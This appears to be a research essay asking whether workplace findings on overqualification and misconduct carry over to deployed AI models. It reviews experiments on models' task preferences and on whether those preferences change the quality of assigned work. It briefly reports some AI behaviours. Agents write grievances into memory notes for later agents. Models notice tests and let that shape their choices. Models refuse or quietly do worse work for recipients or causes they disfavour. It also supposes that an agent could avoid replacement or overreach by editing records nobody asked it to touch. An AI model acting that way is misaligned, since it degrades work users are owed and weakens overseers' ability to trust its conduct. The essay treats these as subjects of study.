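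This counts against relative deprivation, which predicts that unequal rewards should matter most. The evidence isn't strong, because the researchers call the treatment relatively weak and a model that reads about its pay doesn't need the money to live on. They also measured the opinions the models wrote, so the experiment doesn't show whether a badly paid agent would do worse work.

### Why surveys cannot establish a causal chain

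Psychologists call a step between cause and effect, such as deprivation here, a mediator. A survey can prove little about a mediator, as the second study by Luksyte and colleagues illustrates. They recruited American workers online and asked them about overqualification first, deprivation two weeks later and misconduct two weeks after that, and 224 people completed all three surveys. Overqualification correlated with deprivation at 0.44, and deprivation correlated with misconduct at 0.31.

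Suppose deprivation carries the whole effect. With O for perceived overqualification, Z for the mediator and M for misconduct, the correlation between the two ends of the chain should then be the product of the two links:

r(O, M) = r(O, Z) × r(Z, M) = 0.44 × 0.31 ≈ 0.14

The actual correlation was 0.16, so the chain is a plausible explanation. But the same three correlations would also fit the equation if resentment came first and made people both look down on their jobs and misbehave in them, or if the whole chain ran backwards. For example, a man who often skips work may miss a promotion, resent it, and decide that he was always too good for the job.

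Spacing out the questionnaires helps only a little, because someone who reports anger in the second survey may have been angry for years. Researchers would do better to measure every variable in every survey and study the changes, and better still to alter the mediator in an experiment. Even the Air Force study neither tracked changes in boredom or resentment nor tried to alter them.

A further problem is that several mediators can each appear to explain the same small correlation. The usual estimate of how much of it passes through a mediator is

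r(O, Z) × [r(Z, M) − r(O, M) × r(O, Z)] / [1 − r(O, Z)²]

Applied to the correlations among the American workers, the formula attributes 0.13 of the 0.16 to deprivation. It attributes 0.10 to anger about one's job, and 0.18 to the feeling that the job doesn't offer what one wants. These add up to 0.41, more than two and a half times the 0.16 to be explained, because the same people tend to report all three. Deprivation had a correlation of 0.66 with anger and −0.67 with getting what one wants from the job. A survey that measures only one of the three will attribute much of the others' effect to it.

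Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties when they study AI systems. They can start the same model hundreds of times from an identical state, which is impossible with a human worker, and give it the same task while changing only one sentence of what it reads beforehand.

### Poor fit and boredom

Another explanation is that overqualified workers misbehave because the job doesn't suit them. Luksyte and colleagues distinguish two ways a job can suit someone. Demands–abilities fit is the match between a person's skills and what the job requires. Needs–supplies fit is the match between what the person wants from a job and what the job provides. A gifted mathematician who works in a quiet library has poor demands–abilities fit, but if she wants quiet, her needs–supplies fit is excellent.

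Among the American workers, needs–supplies fit was about twice as strongly related to helping colleagues as demands–abilities fit was, and nearly three times as strongly related to engagement. This suggests that unused ability does less harm in itself than not getting what one wants, which would also explain why the Air Force recruits who chose easy jobs seemed content in them.

What people want depends partly on their values, so the team also measured collectivism, or how far people put the group's welfare ahead of their own. Feeling overqualified went with a drop in needs–supplies fit that was more than two and a half times as steep among workers low in collectivism as among those high in it. Collectivism didn't clearly weaken the link between feeling overqualified and feeling deprived in either study. Among the American workers, more collectivist people felt less deprived overall, but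 feeling overqualified went with about as much extra deprivation for them as for others.

The team's full model, which runs from overqualification through fit to behaviour and allows for collectivism, predicted helpfulness, initiative and engagement, but not misconduct. Poor fit could still be a cause, because needs–supplies fit had a correlation of −0.37 with misconduct in the same data. There may have been too little misconduct to study, as the average score was 1.33 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (every day). The researchers also acknowledge that the sample may have been too small for so many variables.

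Boredom is the most familiar form of poor fit. An easy task takes up only part of a worker's attention, so he daydreams and makes careless mistakes, or plays a prank on a colleague for fun. Yang and Li found that people who feel overqualified report more boredom and anger, and that these emotions link overqualification to misconduct and quitting. Because the analysis groups boredom and anger together as negative emotion, it can't isolate the effect of boredom.

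A language model doesn't have spare attention in this sense. If a tracking query needs a one-line answer, the model can write one line and stop, and it computes nothing more until the next message arrives. An agent that runs continuously and checks for work every few minutes is closer to a clerk with idle time, but it has that time only because someone programmed the scaffold to keep calling the model.

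A model might still have the other ingredient, a want that the job doesn't satisfy. Some models show tedium aversion, a tendency to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it is repetitive than when it is creative. This may be such a want. Whether it builds up over time, like boredom, depends on the deployment. For each reply, the model's input, called its context, includes the conversation so far. If the parcel company starts a fresh conversation for each customer, the context for the thousandth query of the day contains none of the earlier ones. If one agent works through a thousand records in a single session, the earlier records may still be in its context when it reaches the last, and they could affect how it handles that one.

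### Anger as a response to stress

A person can be angry about a job without comparing it to anyone else's. In what psychologists call the stressor-emotion model, being stuck in work that wastes one's skills causes stress, as noise or a broken computer would. The stress makes the worker angry, and the angry worker either becomes aggressive or withdraws.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived overqualification, counterproductive work behaviors and withdrawal*, collected data at intervals from 176 full-time employees in China. Those who felt overqualified were more likely to withdraw from their work than to engage in misconduct, and anger connected feeling overqualified to both. The link between feeling overqualified and anger varied with how much people relaxed during breaks, and the researchers recommend relaxation as a remedy. They say their design can't establish causation.

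In *Overqualification and counterproductive work behaviors*, Liu, Luksyte and colleagues (2015) studied 224 workers and their supervisors at a large Chinese manufacturer. Anger at the job linked overqualification to misconduct, as did a weaker sense of being a valued member of the organisation. Both links held whether the workers or their supervisors rated the misconduct. The supervisors' ratings make this better evidence than most because a worker's passing bad mood can't directly affect them, though a supervisor may be quicker to notice faults in someone who sulks.

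Anger also seems to account for deprivation's apparent effect. In the American sample, the correlations imply that deprivation has a standardised coefficient of about 0.30 on misconduct when controlling only for overqualification. Adding anger reduces this to about −0.04, while anger itself has a coefficient of 0.48. Workers who felt deprived but weren't especially angry therefore behaved about as well as anyone else. This pattern would arise if deprivation leads to misconduct by making people angry, but a similar one would arise if a hot temper makes people both feel deprived and misbehave.

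The meta-analysis by Liao and colleagues is consistent with this. They sorted the proposed mediators of the link between overqualification and misconduct into three groups: reasons to work hard, emotions and confidence. The first group, which includes deprivation, fit and attitudes such as commitment to the organisation, accounted for essentially none of the link. Emotions, which include engagement as well as bad moods, accounted for 0.07 of the total of 0.22, while confidence reduced the total by 0.02. This leaves about 0.17 unexplained. Emotion is therefore the best-supported mediator of the three, but it accounts for only about a third of the association.

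A model shares this cause only if its work brings on a state that outlasts the event that triggered it and affects the model's other conduct. DPD's chatbot produced text that read like anger, but one outburst prompted by a customer doesn't show any of these things. A model may also write angry text because it has adopted the persona of an angry employee, which would be a different cause with a similar result.

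A model's context can have some of the same effects as a lasting mood. If a model writes a resentful reply at step 40 of a session, that reply is in its input at step 41 and may make another resentful one more likely. Starting a new session removes this effect completely, so researchers can test for it. If an agent's conduct gets worse over a long, dull session and recovers when they clear the context, something that built up in the context was making it worse. If the agent misbehaves as much at the start as at the end, they should look for the cause in its training or its instructions.

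### Having little to lose

Economists would start with what the job is worth to the person who holds it. Let g be the gain from some misconduct, p the chance of dismissal for it, and L what the worker would lose by dismissal, meaning the value of the job over the next best alternative. A worker who cares only about money will misbehave when

g > p × L

Suppose a technician can gain $200 by padding her hours, with a 1 per cent chance that her employer finds out and dismisses her. If the job leads to a good career and is worth $40,000 more to her than the alternative, the expected loss from cheating is $400, which exceeds the gain, so she stays honest. If the job leads nowhere and is worth only $10,000 more, the expected loss is $100, so she pads her hours even if she isn't bored or angry.

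Surplus ability can lower L in two ways. An easy job may teach little that other employers will pay for, and an able person may quickly find another job just as good. The best evidence for the first is indirect. The Air Force recruits with more surplus ability were in jobs whose civilian counterparts pay less. As evidence for the second, Liao and colleagues found that feeling overqualified was associated with a greater loss of motivation in richer countries than in poorer ones, and they reason that people in richer countries have more alternatives. But people in richer countries may also expect more from a job, and the finding is about motivation, not misconduct.

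This explanation is the hardest to apply to a machine, even though it needs no feelings. The parcel company's model earns nothing, has no career and can't leave for a rival carrier. Its weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay the same while it serves customers, so a conversation can reward or punish it only if a developer later trains on the transcript. The scores a model gets in training do shape how it behaves afterwards, but this is more like forming a person's habits during their upbringing than paying them for their work.

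A model might act as if it had a stake, for example by trying to avoid being replaced, and experimenters can test for this. Such behaviour alone wouldn't link misbehaviour to surplus ability. If L is zero for a model, it is zero in every deployment, whether the model tracks parcels or proves theorems. The incentive account would predict worse conduct in easy jobs only if the model valued keeping a demanding job more than keeping an easy one.

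### Confidence from spare skill

According to the opposing account, the same surplus leads to better work. A worker with skill to spare expects to cope with whatever the job brings and feels in control of it. She sets herself harder goals, persists when things go wrong and has time to help others. Feeling in control may also help her resist the temptation to break rules.

Liao and colleagues found that perceived overqualification had a correlation of 0.15 with both people's belief in their own ability and their sense of control. In their model, confidence raised performance on the job's own tasks by 0.06, while emotions lowered it by 0.06 and weaker reasons to work hard by another 0.02. The correlation between overqualification and task performance may therefore be near zero because these effects cancel out.

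Yang and Li, by contrast, found no significant overall link between overqualification and a positive view of oneself. The relationship was positive in collectivist settings and negative in less collectivist ones. *Antecedents and consequences of perceived overqualification* (2026), a systematic review, leaves open whether overqualification is a liability or a resource, and notes that good leadership can turn it towards innovation and creativity.

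An AI system can get most of this benefit without having any confidence. A model whose ability far exceeds what the task requires makes fewer errors and has less need for shortcuts. It should therefore behave better on easy tasks than on tasks near the limit of its ability, which is the opposite of what the other explanations predict.

The same spare capacity that makes an employee helpful could lead an AI agent outside its task, even without any ill feeling. The coworkers who rated the university staff were asked, among other things, whether a colleague takes the initiative at once even when others don't. Employers generally like that in a person, but an AI agent that showed initiative by correcting customer records nobody asked it to touch would be overreaching.

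### How a deployed model differs from an employee

A clerk can be overqualified for his job for years, but an instance of the parcel company's model, meaning one running conversation, may last only two minutes. Other instances of the same model may be writing software or checking proofs for other customers at the same time, so it isn't obvious what is underused. The model as a whole gets plenty of demanding work, and an instance with easy work ends before any frustration could build up.

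Memory can change this. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes AI Village, a project in which agents leave notes for later versions of themselves. The notes contain lessons, handover instructions, personal essays and poems. The article also warns that when one agent makes a false statement, others can write it down and base decisions on it. A grievance could spread in the same way.

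Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, the researchers' own account of the overwork experiment, reports that some agents became more likely to doubt the legitimacy of the system they worked in, and that they included such attitudes when asked to write instructions for future agents. A file can therefore carry a complaint from one session to the next, but this doesn't show that the next agent will adopt the complaint, let alone act on it. An operator who reads the file can also delete the complaint.

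A model also doesn't apply for the parcel job and can't resign from it. In human data, people who chose jobs below their qualifications and are content in them may hide the harm to others, and models include no such volunteers. But models may not be disappointed either, since a model that never hoped for a better position loses nothing by being given this one. A model can't stay away from work, as many of the employees Zhang and colleagues studied did, so the closest it can come is to make less effort.

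The correlation between overqualification and misbehavior among workers describes differences between individuals, so one clerk in fifty may steal while the others don't. Instances of a single AI model share the same weights, so if the model tended to misbehave in dull jobs, all of them could do so at once. A developer who removed that tendency in training would also remove it from every copy, which an employer can't do with a workforce.

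### Whether a functional equivalent is enough

A defender of the analogy can reply that much of this is irrelevant, because the analogy only requires that low-demand work bring on some state in the model that makes misconduct more likely. That state need not involve feeling resentment, since a sabotaged database harms a company either way.

The reply is right about feelings, but whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against Hesse. In her example, scientists developed the theory of heat by comparing heat to a flowing fluid, and she held that the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, isn't conserved. Whether a model feels anything would be essential to an argument about its welfare, but not to a prediction about whether it will alter a customer's record.

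But the reply also makes the analogy harder to establish, because a state is functionally equivalent to boredom only if it has boredom's causes as well as its effects. Otherwise one could call the cause of any misbehaviour in a dull job "functional boredom" and declare the analogy proved. If a model skips half its records because training rewarded short answers, its behaviour has a cause that no bored clerk shares, and it might skip just as many in an interesting job.

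To establish an equivalent, researchers would have to show that work below the model's ability produces the state even when repetition, supervision and access are held constant. They would also have to show that the model's conduct changes with the state, so that removing the state restores good behaviour. Complaints by the model wouldn't be enough, just as the university staff's sense of deprivation didn't predict how their coworkers rated them.

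The table sets out what each cause needs and what an experiment would have to settle.

| Cause | What it requires | Counterpart in a deployed model | To settle by experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative deprivation | A view of what one deserves | Uncertain | Does learning that other agents get better terms change conduct on the same task? |
| | A comparison group and lasting memory | Usually absent, but an operator can supply both | Do agents act on grievances they read in memory files? |
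| Poor fit and boredom | Wants that the job fails to meet | Uncertain | Does easier work lower effort when it is no more repetitive? |
| | Spare attention and a state that builds up | No idle attention; build-up possible within a long session | Does conduct worsen over a session and recover after a reset? |
| Anger | A state that outlasts its trigger and affects other acts | Uncertain; text in the context could play this part | Does hostile text from one task affect conduct on an unrelated one? |
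| Weak incentives | A stake in the job and somewhere better to go | Absent in ordinary deployments | Does a model act as if it had more to lose in a demanding job? |
| Confidence | Spare skill and freedom to use it | Skill present; freedom depends on permissions | Does more surplus reduce errors, increase overreach, or both? |

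## Whether AI models prefer demanding work to tedious work

Boredom could explain an AI model's misbehaviour only if the model wants something that its task doesn't provide. Asking models about their preferences gives little evidence, because a language model can write a convincing complaint about data entry whether or not it would avoid data entry if given the choice. Researchers get better evidence by letting a model choose between two tasks and making it do the one it picked. In such tests, models have tended to avoid mechanical work, and Anthropic's recent models have tended to pick difficult tasks over trivial ones. Neither result shows that a model dislikes a task just because the task is far below its ability.

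### Measuring preferences without assuming feelings

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which economists infer from people's choices. Someone may say in a survey that he likes documentaries but watch football every night. A model's revealed preference is a stable disposition to choose one kind of task over another, which it could have without feeling anything. Suppose the parcel company repeatedly offers its model a choice between checking 20 postcodes and answering one complicated complaint. If the model picks the complaint in 80 of 100 trials, it prefers complaints in this sense.

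Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, point out that most earlier studies collected stated preferences. In their experiments, the model writes its choice on the first line of its answer and then starts on the chosen task in the same answer. They took the idea from experimental economics, where people have more reason to choose honestly if they must live with the result. A model has much less at stake than a person, since its choice only changes what it writes next. But the choice still has a consequence, which makes it a better guide to conduct than a stated preference.

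A model's choice between tasks can depend on the order in which they are presented rather than on the tasks themselves. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between two work assignments, it favoured whichever came first by odds of 257 to 1. The researchers therefore randomise the order so that this kind of bias isn't mistaken for a preference for either task.

### The tedium experiment

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers. The weakest was Llama 3.1 8B, and the strongest were GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. In each trial, the model chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other.

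The three tedious tasks were converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, writing numbers as Roman numerals and putting words in alphabetical order. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, composing one-sentence metaphors and inventing joke meanings for acronyms, such as "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA. For most tasks, the smallest choice was between 5 and 10 items and the largest was between 80 and 160. Metaphors take more words, so those choices ranged from 1 or 2 items to 16 or 32. Each model completed 30 trials at each of five sizes, making 150 choices per task and 900 in all.

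A model that picks the shorter list may only be saving words, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks at similar lengths. For each model and task they fitted the curve

P(shorter) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·log₂T)))

where T is the average length of the model's output for the shorter version. They counted length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and included any reasoning the model wrote before its answer. The curve gives the chance that the model picks the shorter version at each length. Its average height over the model's usual range of lengths is a single number, A, between 0 and 1. The aversion gap is then

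Δ = A(tedious) − A(creative)

For example, a model that picks the shorter list 75 per cent of the time for tedious tasks and 55 per cent of the time for creative ones has a gap of 0.20. A model that avoided long lists regardless of the kind of task would have high percentages for both, and its gap would be near zero.

Models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and the gap was wider in more capable models. Nine of the 20 always reason before they answer. Among these, the gap had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's score on a general index of capability. Among the nine that answered without reasoning, the correlation was 0.58, with a p-value of 0.10: if capability and the gap were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would turn up about one time in ten. (The remaining two models adjust how much they reason.)

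Nine models is a small sample, so by the standard calculation the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.96 for the reasoning models and from −0.14 to 0.90 for the others. When the researchers compared only the models' rankings, the correlation for the non-reasoning group fell to 0.28. They also tried six other measures of capability, including a test of graduate-level science and the model's release date. All the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.50 to 0.90 for reasoning models and from 0.32 to 0.78 for the rest. The trend is probably real among reasoning models and could be chance among the others. Wang and colleagues don't claim that capability causes it, and more capable models also tend to be newer and to have had different training.

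A habit of choosing by position may be one reason the trend is weaker in the non-reasoning group. A model that always takes the first option gets the shorter list half the time on every task, so its gap is zero whatever it prefers. In the team's experiment with pairs of questions, the non-reasoning models' average position habit was strong enough to decide about 79 per cent of choices between equally attractive options, compared with 63 per cent for the reasoning models.

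The results on the creative tasks suggest that surplus ability alone doesn't put models off work, even though the trend fits that explanation. The tasks are the same for every model, so a more capable model has a larger surplus on all of them. If that surplus were enough to make work unattractive, the more capable reasoning models should have wanted to write fewer metaphors, but they tended to choose the longer list more often.

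### Whether training explains the aversion

Wang and colleagues argue that developers didn't deliberately train models to avoid tedium. Companies sell AI largely to take over dull work, and training often rewards models for doing it. A preference for writing less can't explain the avoidance either, because the comparison with creative tasks accounts for length, and developers train reasoning models to write more. The more capable models also don't avoid effort in general. When the researchers gave models free time with a command line and a web browser, the more capable ones used the tools more (r = 0.65). Developers also train models to act as helpful assistants, which shouldn't mind sorting a long list.

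This is a good argument that the aversion wasn't trained deliberately, but models could have acquired it by accident. They learn from text by people, many of whom have written at length about how dull data entry is. One way to check would be to test base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. If a base model already favoured the short list of temperatures, the aversion would have come from the text. The study includes no base models, so it can't show when in training the aversion appears.

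Models may also have learned this aversion to tedious tasks from being rewarded for correct answers, since the tedious tasks have right answers, unlike the creative ones. A model that converts each temperature correctly 99 per cent of the time will get a list of 80 entirely right 45 per cent of the time, and a list of 160 only 20 per cent of the time. If its developer rewarded only flawless answers, the model could have learned to prefer short lists when someone can check the result, but not when the task is writing metaphors. It counts against this explanation that more capable models have a stronger aversion, even though they make fewer mistakes and so have less to gain from a short list. A repetitive task that a model can hardly get wrong, such as copying one word onto every line, would help to distinguish dislike of tedium from avoidance of errors.

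### Choices among more varied tasks

In the tedium experiment, the model chose only how much of a task to do. The same team also had models choose between questions, most of them from Quora, and between assignments from 44 occupations. The models preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and professional and scientific work to real estate. Their favourite questions were written by a language model. The researchers had given it essays that models wrote when free to write about anything, and asked it for questions that would elicit similar essays. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. So tedium is one of several things the models dislike, and some of the others have little to do with how demanding the work is.

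Evidence about difficulty comes from the developer Anthropic, which studies the preferences of its Claude models partly because it is unsure whether their welfare matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a test with 3,600 tasks. Anthropic based 3,170 of them on everyday requests from real use. The other 430 were unusual, such as requests for harmful help and invitations to explore any topic the model liked. The model saw the tasks in pairs and completed the one it preferred. After 50 rounds each task had an Elo rating, as chess players do. The chance that the model picks task 1 over task 2 is

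P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings, so a lead of 200 points means a win about 76 per cent of the time.

A second language model scored the tasks on seven scales, including difficulty, which ran from 0 for a lookup with a one-word answer to 10 for research. Difficulty, helpfulness and harmlessness were the three best predictors of which tasks models chose. The correlation between difficulty and the ratings seemed to rise with model capability and was highest for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also the only Claude model tested that had a significant preference for tasks with more agency, meaning freedom to decide what to do.

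This is better evidence of a preference for demanding work than the tedium experiment, because the tasks here differed in difficulty. But difficulty also correlated with complexity (0.83) and novelty (0.76). Suppose only complexity attracted the model, and complexity correlated with its choices at 0.4 (an invented figure). Difficulty would still correlate with those choices at about 0.33 (0.83 × 0.4) without affecting them. Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones.

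A follow-up experiment has the same limitation. Mythos Preview showed as strong a preference for inventing systems of music, mathematics or ecology as for inventing languages. When the researchers reduced the language task to a vocabulary list, the preference for it became much weaker. A vocabulary list is both easier and more repetitive than a grammar, so either difference could explain the change.

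The lowest-rated tasks were mostly requests to harm somebody, such as helping a car dealership employee secretly wreck a customer's car, rather than dull tasks. One of the highest-rated was a worried owner's request for help understanding an old dog's blood test, which is not research-level work. At the extremes, a task's effect on people seems to matter more than its difficulty.

The rankings stayed fairly stable when Anthropic changed the wording, including in a version where the model didn't have to do the task it chose and another where other agents would do the tasks it didn't choose. Most of the resulting rankings correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.89. But when Anthropic asked the model to pick the more helpful task, the ranking correlated only 0.48 with the model's ordinary preferences. In one case, Mythos Preview judged a cheap water filter more useful but chose to develop an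 art experience about how an animal senses the world.

Anthropic also measured patterns of activity inside the models that correspond to emotion words. In Mythos Preview, the patterns for "indifferent" and "resigned" were stronger for tasks with lower ratings (correlations of −0.61 and −0.54), while the pattern for "awestruck" was stronger for tasks with higher ratings (0.50). This is weak evidence that low-rated tasks bore the model, since it may represent indifference only because people tend to be indifferent to such tasks.

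If easy work distressed models, they might also show it in ordinary conversations. Anthropic found negative emotion in 1.7 per cent of the Claude conversations it analysed, and 97 per cent of those involved both a failed task and criticism from the user. Positive emotion usually appeared when Claude helped someone successfully. The models thus expressed distress mostly after failing, which is more likely when a task is too hard than when it is too easy. A bored model might not express its boredom, so this evidence can't rule boredom out.

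Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the model's welfare as broadly similar to that of earlier models and again attributes nearly all negative emotion in deployment to task failure. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the November model's welfare assessment. These general judgements don't establish whether the preference for difficult tasks has continued to grow.

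Newer models are also better at noticing tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit conversations, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. Wang and colleagues think this matters less when measuring preferences, because it isn't obvious which answer is right. In the tedium experiment, a model trying to impress its examiners would presumably have taken the longer list.

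### An extreme case of a trivial task

Anthropic's April card also describes informal tests of a task that demands very little: replying to a user who sends only the word "hi", over and over. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became irritated, warned that it would stop responding and then did so. Claude Opus 4 offered a fun fact about each number as the count of messages rose, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies.

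Anthropic first studied the behaviour at scale with Mythos Preview. For about seven turns the model was confused and remarked on the pattern. Then it settled on a way to entertain itself, often a serial story, which it made increasingly elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. In one story, eleven animals from a land called Hi-topia set out to confront a villain named Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. In another, a tower grew by one floor with every "hi". The model often invited the user to say "hi" again, but it also tried to get the user to send something else and described how enthusiastically it would reply. Many of the stories touched on loneliness or a wish to be heard. Eventually the replies shrank to an emoji or two, or to "hi".

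The model had no other task to choose, so the test doesn't reveal a preference or show that it told stories out of boredom. Its enthusiasm for another message is only a stated preference. The stories may also have continued because a model with a long story in its context is likely to extend it, and a user's continued replies may look like interest. A parcel company wouldn't want animal stories on its help page, but for most of the conversation the model was making more effort than the task required.

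The user's messages were also both trivial and repetitive. Researchers could test these separately by sending a different greeting each time, or the same difficult mathematics question a hundred times. If the long stories appeared only when the message was repeated, repetition would explain them better than easiness.

### Tedious work and easy work

A task is tedious if it repeats the same mechanical step many times, and easy if it requires much less ability than the model has. Tasks are often both, but a task can be one without the other.

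| | Repetitive | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Convert 40 temperatures | Answer 40 unrelated general-knowledge questions |
| Hard | Check 40 long proofs of the same kind | Solve 40 unrelated research problems |

All six tasks in the tedium experiment were simple. A frontier model can write an acceptable metaphor about as reliably as it can sort a list of words, so it had much more capability than it needed for both the creative and the tedious tasks. The gap Δ is the difference between the results for the two kinds of task, so any dislike that applies equally to both cancels out. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected a general dislike of work below a model's ability, however strong.

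The result might still bear on spare ability. Creative tasks, such as writing a metaphor, may appeal to able models because the work can always be improved, which leaves room to use more ability than the task strictly needs. Converting 50 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves no such room, because the answer is 10 degrees however able the model is. This preference would be close to what overqualified workers want from a job, but showing that models have it would take a different experiment.

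### A test that varies only difficulty

Such an experiment could offer a model two lists of 20 multiple-choice mathematics questions, one at school level and one at university level, with a single letter as the answer to each question. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so the researchers would first measure how many tokens the model spends on each question and then match the lists by total tokens. Both lists should be easy enough that the model almost never makes a mistake. Otherwise, it might choose the school questions to avoid failing. The model's near-perfect scores wouldn't show which questions are easier, so the difficulty ratings would have to come from weaker models that get some questions wrong.

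Other trials would keep difficulty the same and vary repetition, for instance by setting 20 questions about one theorem against 20 about different theorems. The researchers could then fit

log-odds of choosing list 1 = α + β(D₁ − D₂) + γ(R₁ − R₂) + δ(L₁ − L₂)

where list 1 is the one the model sees first, D is difficulty, R is repetitiveness and L is length. The term α absorbs any position habit. If β is positive, the model prefers harder work even when length and repetition are equal. If γ is negative, it dislikes repetition. The tedium experiment is compatible with a negative γ and a β of zero, in which case a model would be as content with easy, varied work as with hard, varied work.

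A positive β could mean that the model likes university mathematics rather than that it dislikes having surplus ability. If the model disliked each extra point of surplus equally, its ability C would cancel out of the comparison, since (C − D₂) − (C − D₁) = D₁ − D₂, and no choice between two lists could distinguish a dislike of surplus from a liking for difficulty. The two can be distinguished only if the dislike doesn't grow evenly with the surplus, for example if it begins once the surplus is large. A small model with little surplus on either list should then be nearly indifferent between them, while a larger model from the same family, with similar training, should choose the harder one.

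## Whether a model's dislike of a task changes how it does the task

The parcel company gives its model tasks without asking whether it would rather check postcodes or answer complaints. In a job like this, a preference between tasks creates pressure only if it also affects how well the model does work it didn't choose. People can dislike a task and still do it well. A nurse may hate night shifts and swap them whenever she can, yet look after her patients just as carefully when she works one.

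Researchers know more about what makes a model choose one task over another than about how its preferences affect its work. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that tracks which tasks the model Gemma-3-27B prefers. By strengthening the pattern for one task and weakening it for another, they could move the chance that the model picked the first task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. They did not measure how well the model did the task it picked.

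If dislike does affect assigned work, the first thing to check for is reduced effort, since overqualified employees in one Chinese study withdrew from their work more than they broke rules. Two experiments from 2026 tested for reduced effort by attaching something a model likes or dislikes to an ordinary task.

### When the model likes or dislikes who benefits

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues tested five frontier models from two unnamed developers. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. They first had each model choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and separately rank 36 of them. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model, where 1 means identical orders.

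The team then gave the models work to do in separate conversations and checked whether the preferences carried over.

| Outcome | Where the link held | Rank correlation with preference |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients to support | All five models | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 | All five | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Willingness to give donation advice | All five | 0.57 to 0.83 |
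| Accuracy on reading questions | Two of five | 0.55 and 0.64 |
| Willingness to answer reading questions | One of the three that ever refused | 0.69 |
| Success on longer tasks with tools | None | No significant difference |

The results on advice are the least surprising, because asking which recipient a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. The prompt for the paired choices also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to be less helpful about recipients they ranked low, yet the researchers had to repeat requests about those recipients more often to get an answer. A user who got such a refusal couldn't know that the model's preferences had played a part.

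For the reading questions, the model answered yes or no about a short passage. It was told that the user was in a competition and would donate the prize money to a named recipient if the answer was right. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, two showed no significant relationship, and one tended to be less accurate when it preferred the recipient. Where there was an effect, it was tiny. In the model with the correlation of 0.64, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A rank correlation can be high even when the rise is very small, because it measures how regularly accuracy rises with preference.

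The experiments on longer tasks were too small to show whether the half-point drop seen on the reading questions also occurs in agents' work. Slama and colleagues ran 53 general assistant tasks and 16 hacking challenges, repeating each one five times for each of a model's five favourite and five least favourite recipients. That makes 1,325 attempts per group on the assistant tasks. If a model solves about half of them and the attempts are independent, the groups would have to differ by about 4 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, or by about 7 points on the hacking challenges.

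The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs a correct answer, or that the preferences may be shallow associations learned from text, strong enough to rank charities but too weak to change much else. If the first explanation is right, a model with weaker training in helpfulness might act on its preferences more. The experiment also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so it provides little evidence about how a model would act if it had time to think about who benefits.

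### Offering a model an outcome it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used tasks where the quality of the work can vary more than that of a yes-or-no answer. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, but left out the most capable models of the time because they cost too much. Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people of one nationality or another, or adopting one of two public policies. The researchers fitted a ranking to these choices, and it correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices they had held back.

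Next, each model wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. It wrote each piece twice. Both prompts said a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if judges picked the piece as the best, but one named an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other named one from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two pieces without seeing the outcomes. Across 8,400 pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie (95 per cent interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage.

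A flawed experiment could produce the same result if the judges could not tell a good essay from a slightly better one, or if the models wrote at one fixed level whatever the prompt contained. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman ran the same tasks with a good cause, a children's hospital, at stake in both prompts, and added a plea for maximum effort to one of them. The piece written after the plea won 76.8 per cent of the time, and the improvement was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations. The three exceptions were all translations. The models could therefore do better work than they did without the plea, and the judges could recognise it.

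The first result is informative because the plea raised the win rate 26.8 points above chance, while the top of the interval for preferred outcomes is 3.6 points above chance. If a preferred outcome has any effect on these tasks, it is probably less than a seventh as large as the plea's. A wider gap in the models' preferences made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

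Another comparison counts against the possibility that the models ignored the sponsor altogether. When the sponsor's cause was one that developers have probably trained models to reject as harmful, the work beat work with no cause attached only 40.5 per cent of the time, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. Some models thus did worse work for such a cause without openly declining. This is the closest either study comes to an employee dragging his feet, but the models were reacting to harm, which a dull task such as tracking a parcel doesn't involve.

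### Liking the reward and liking the work

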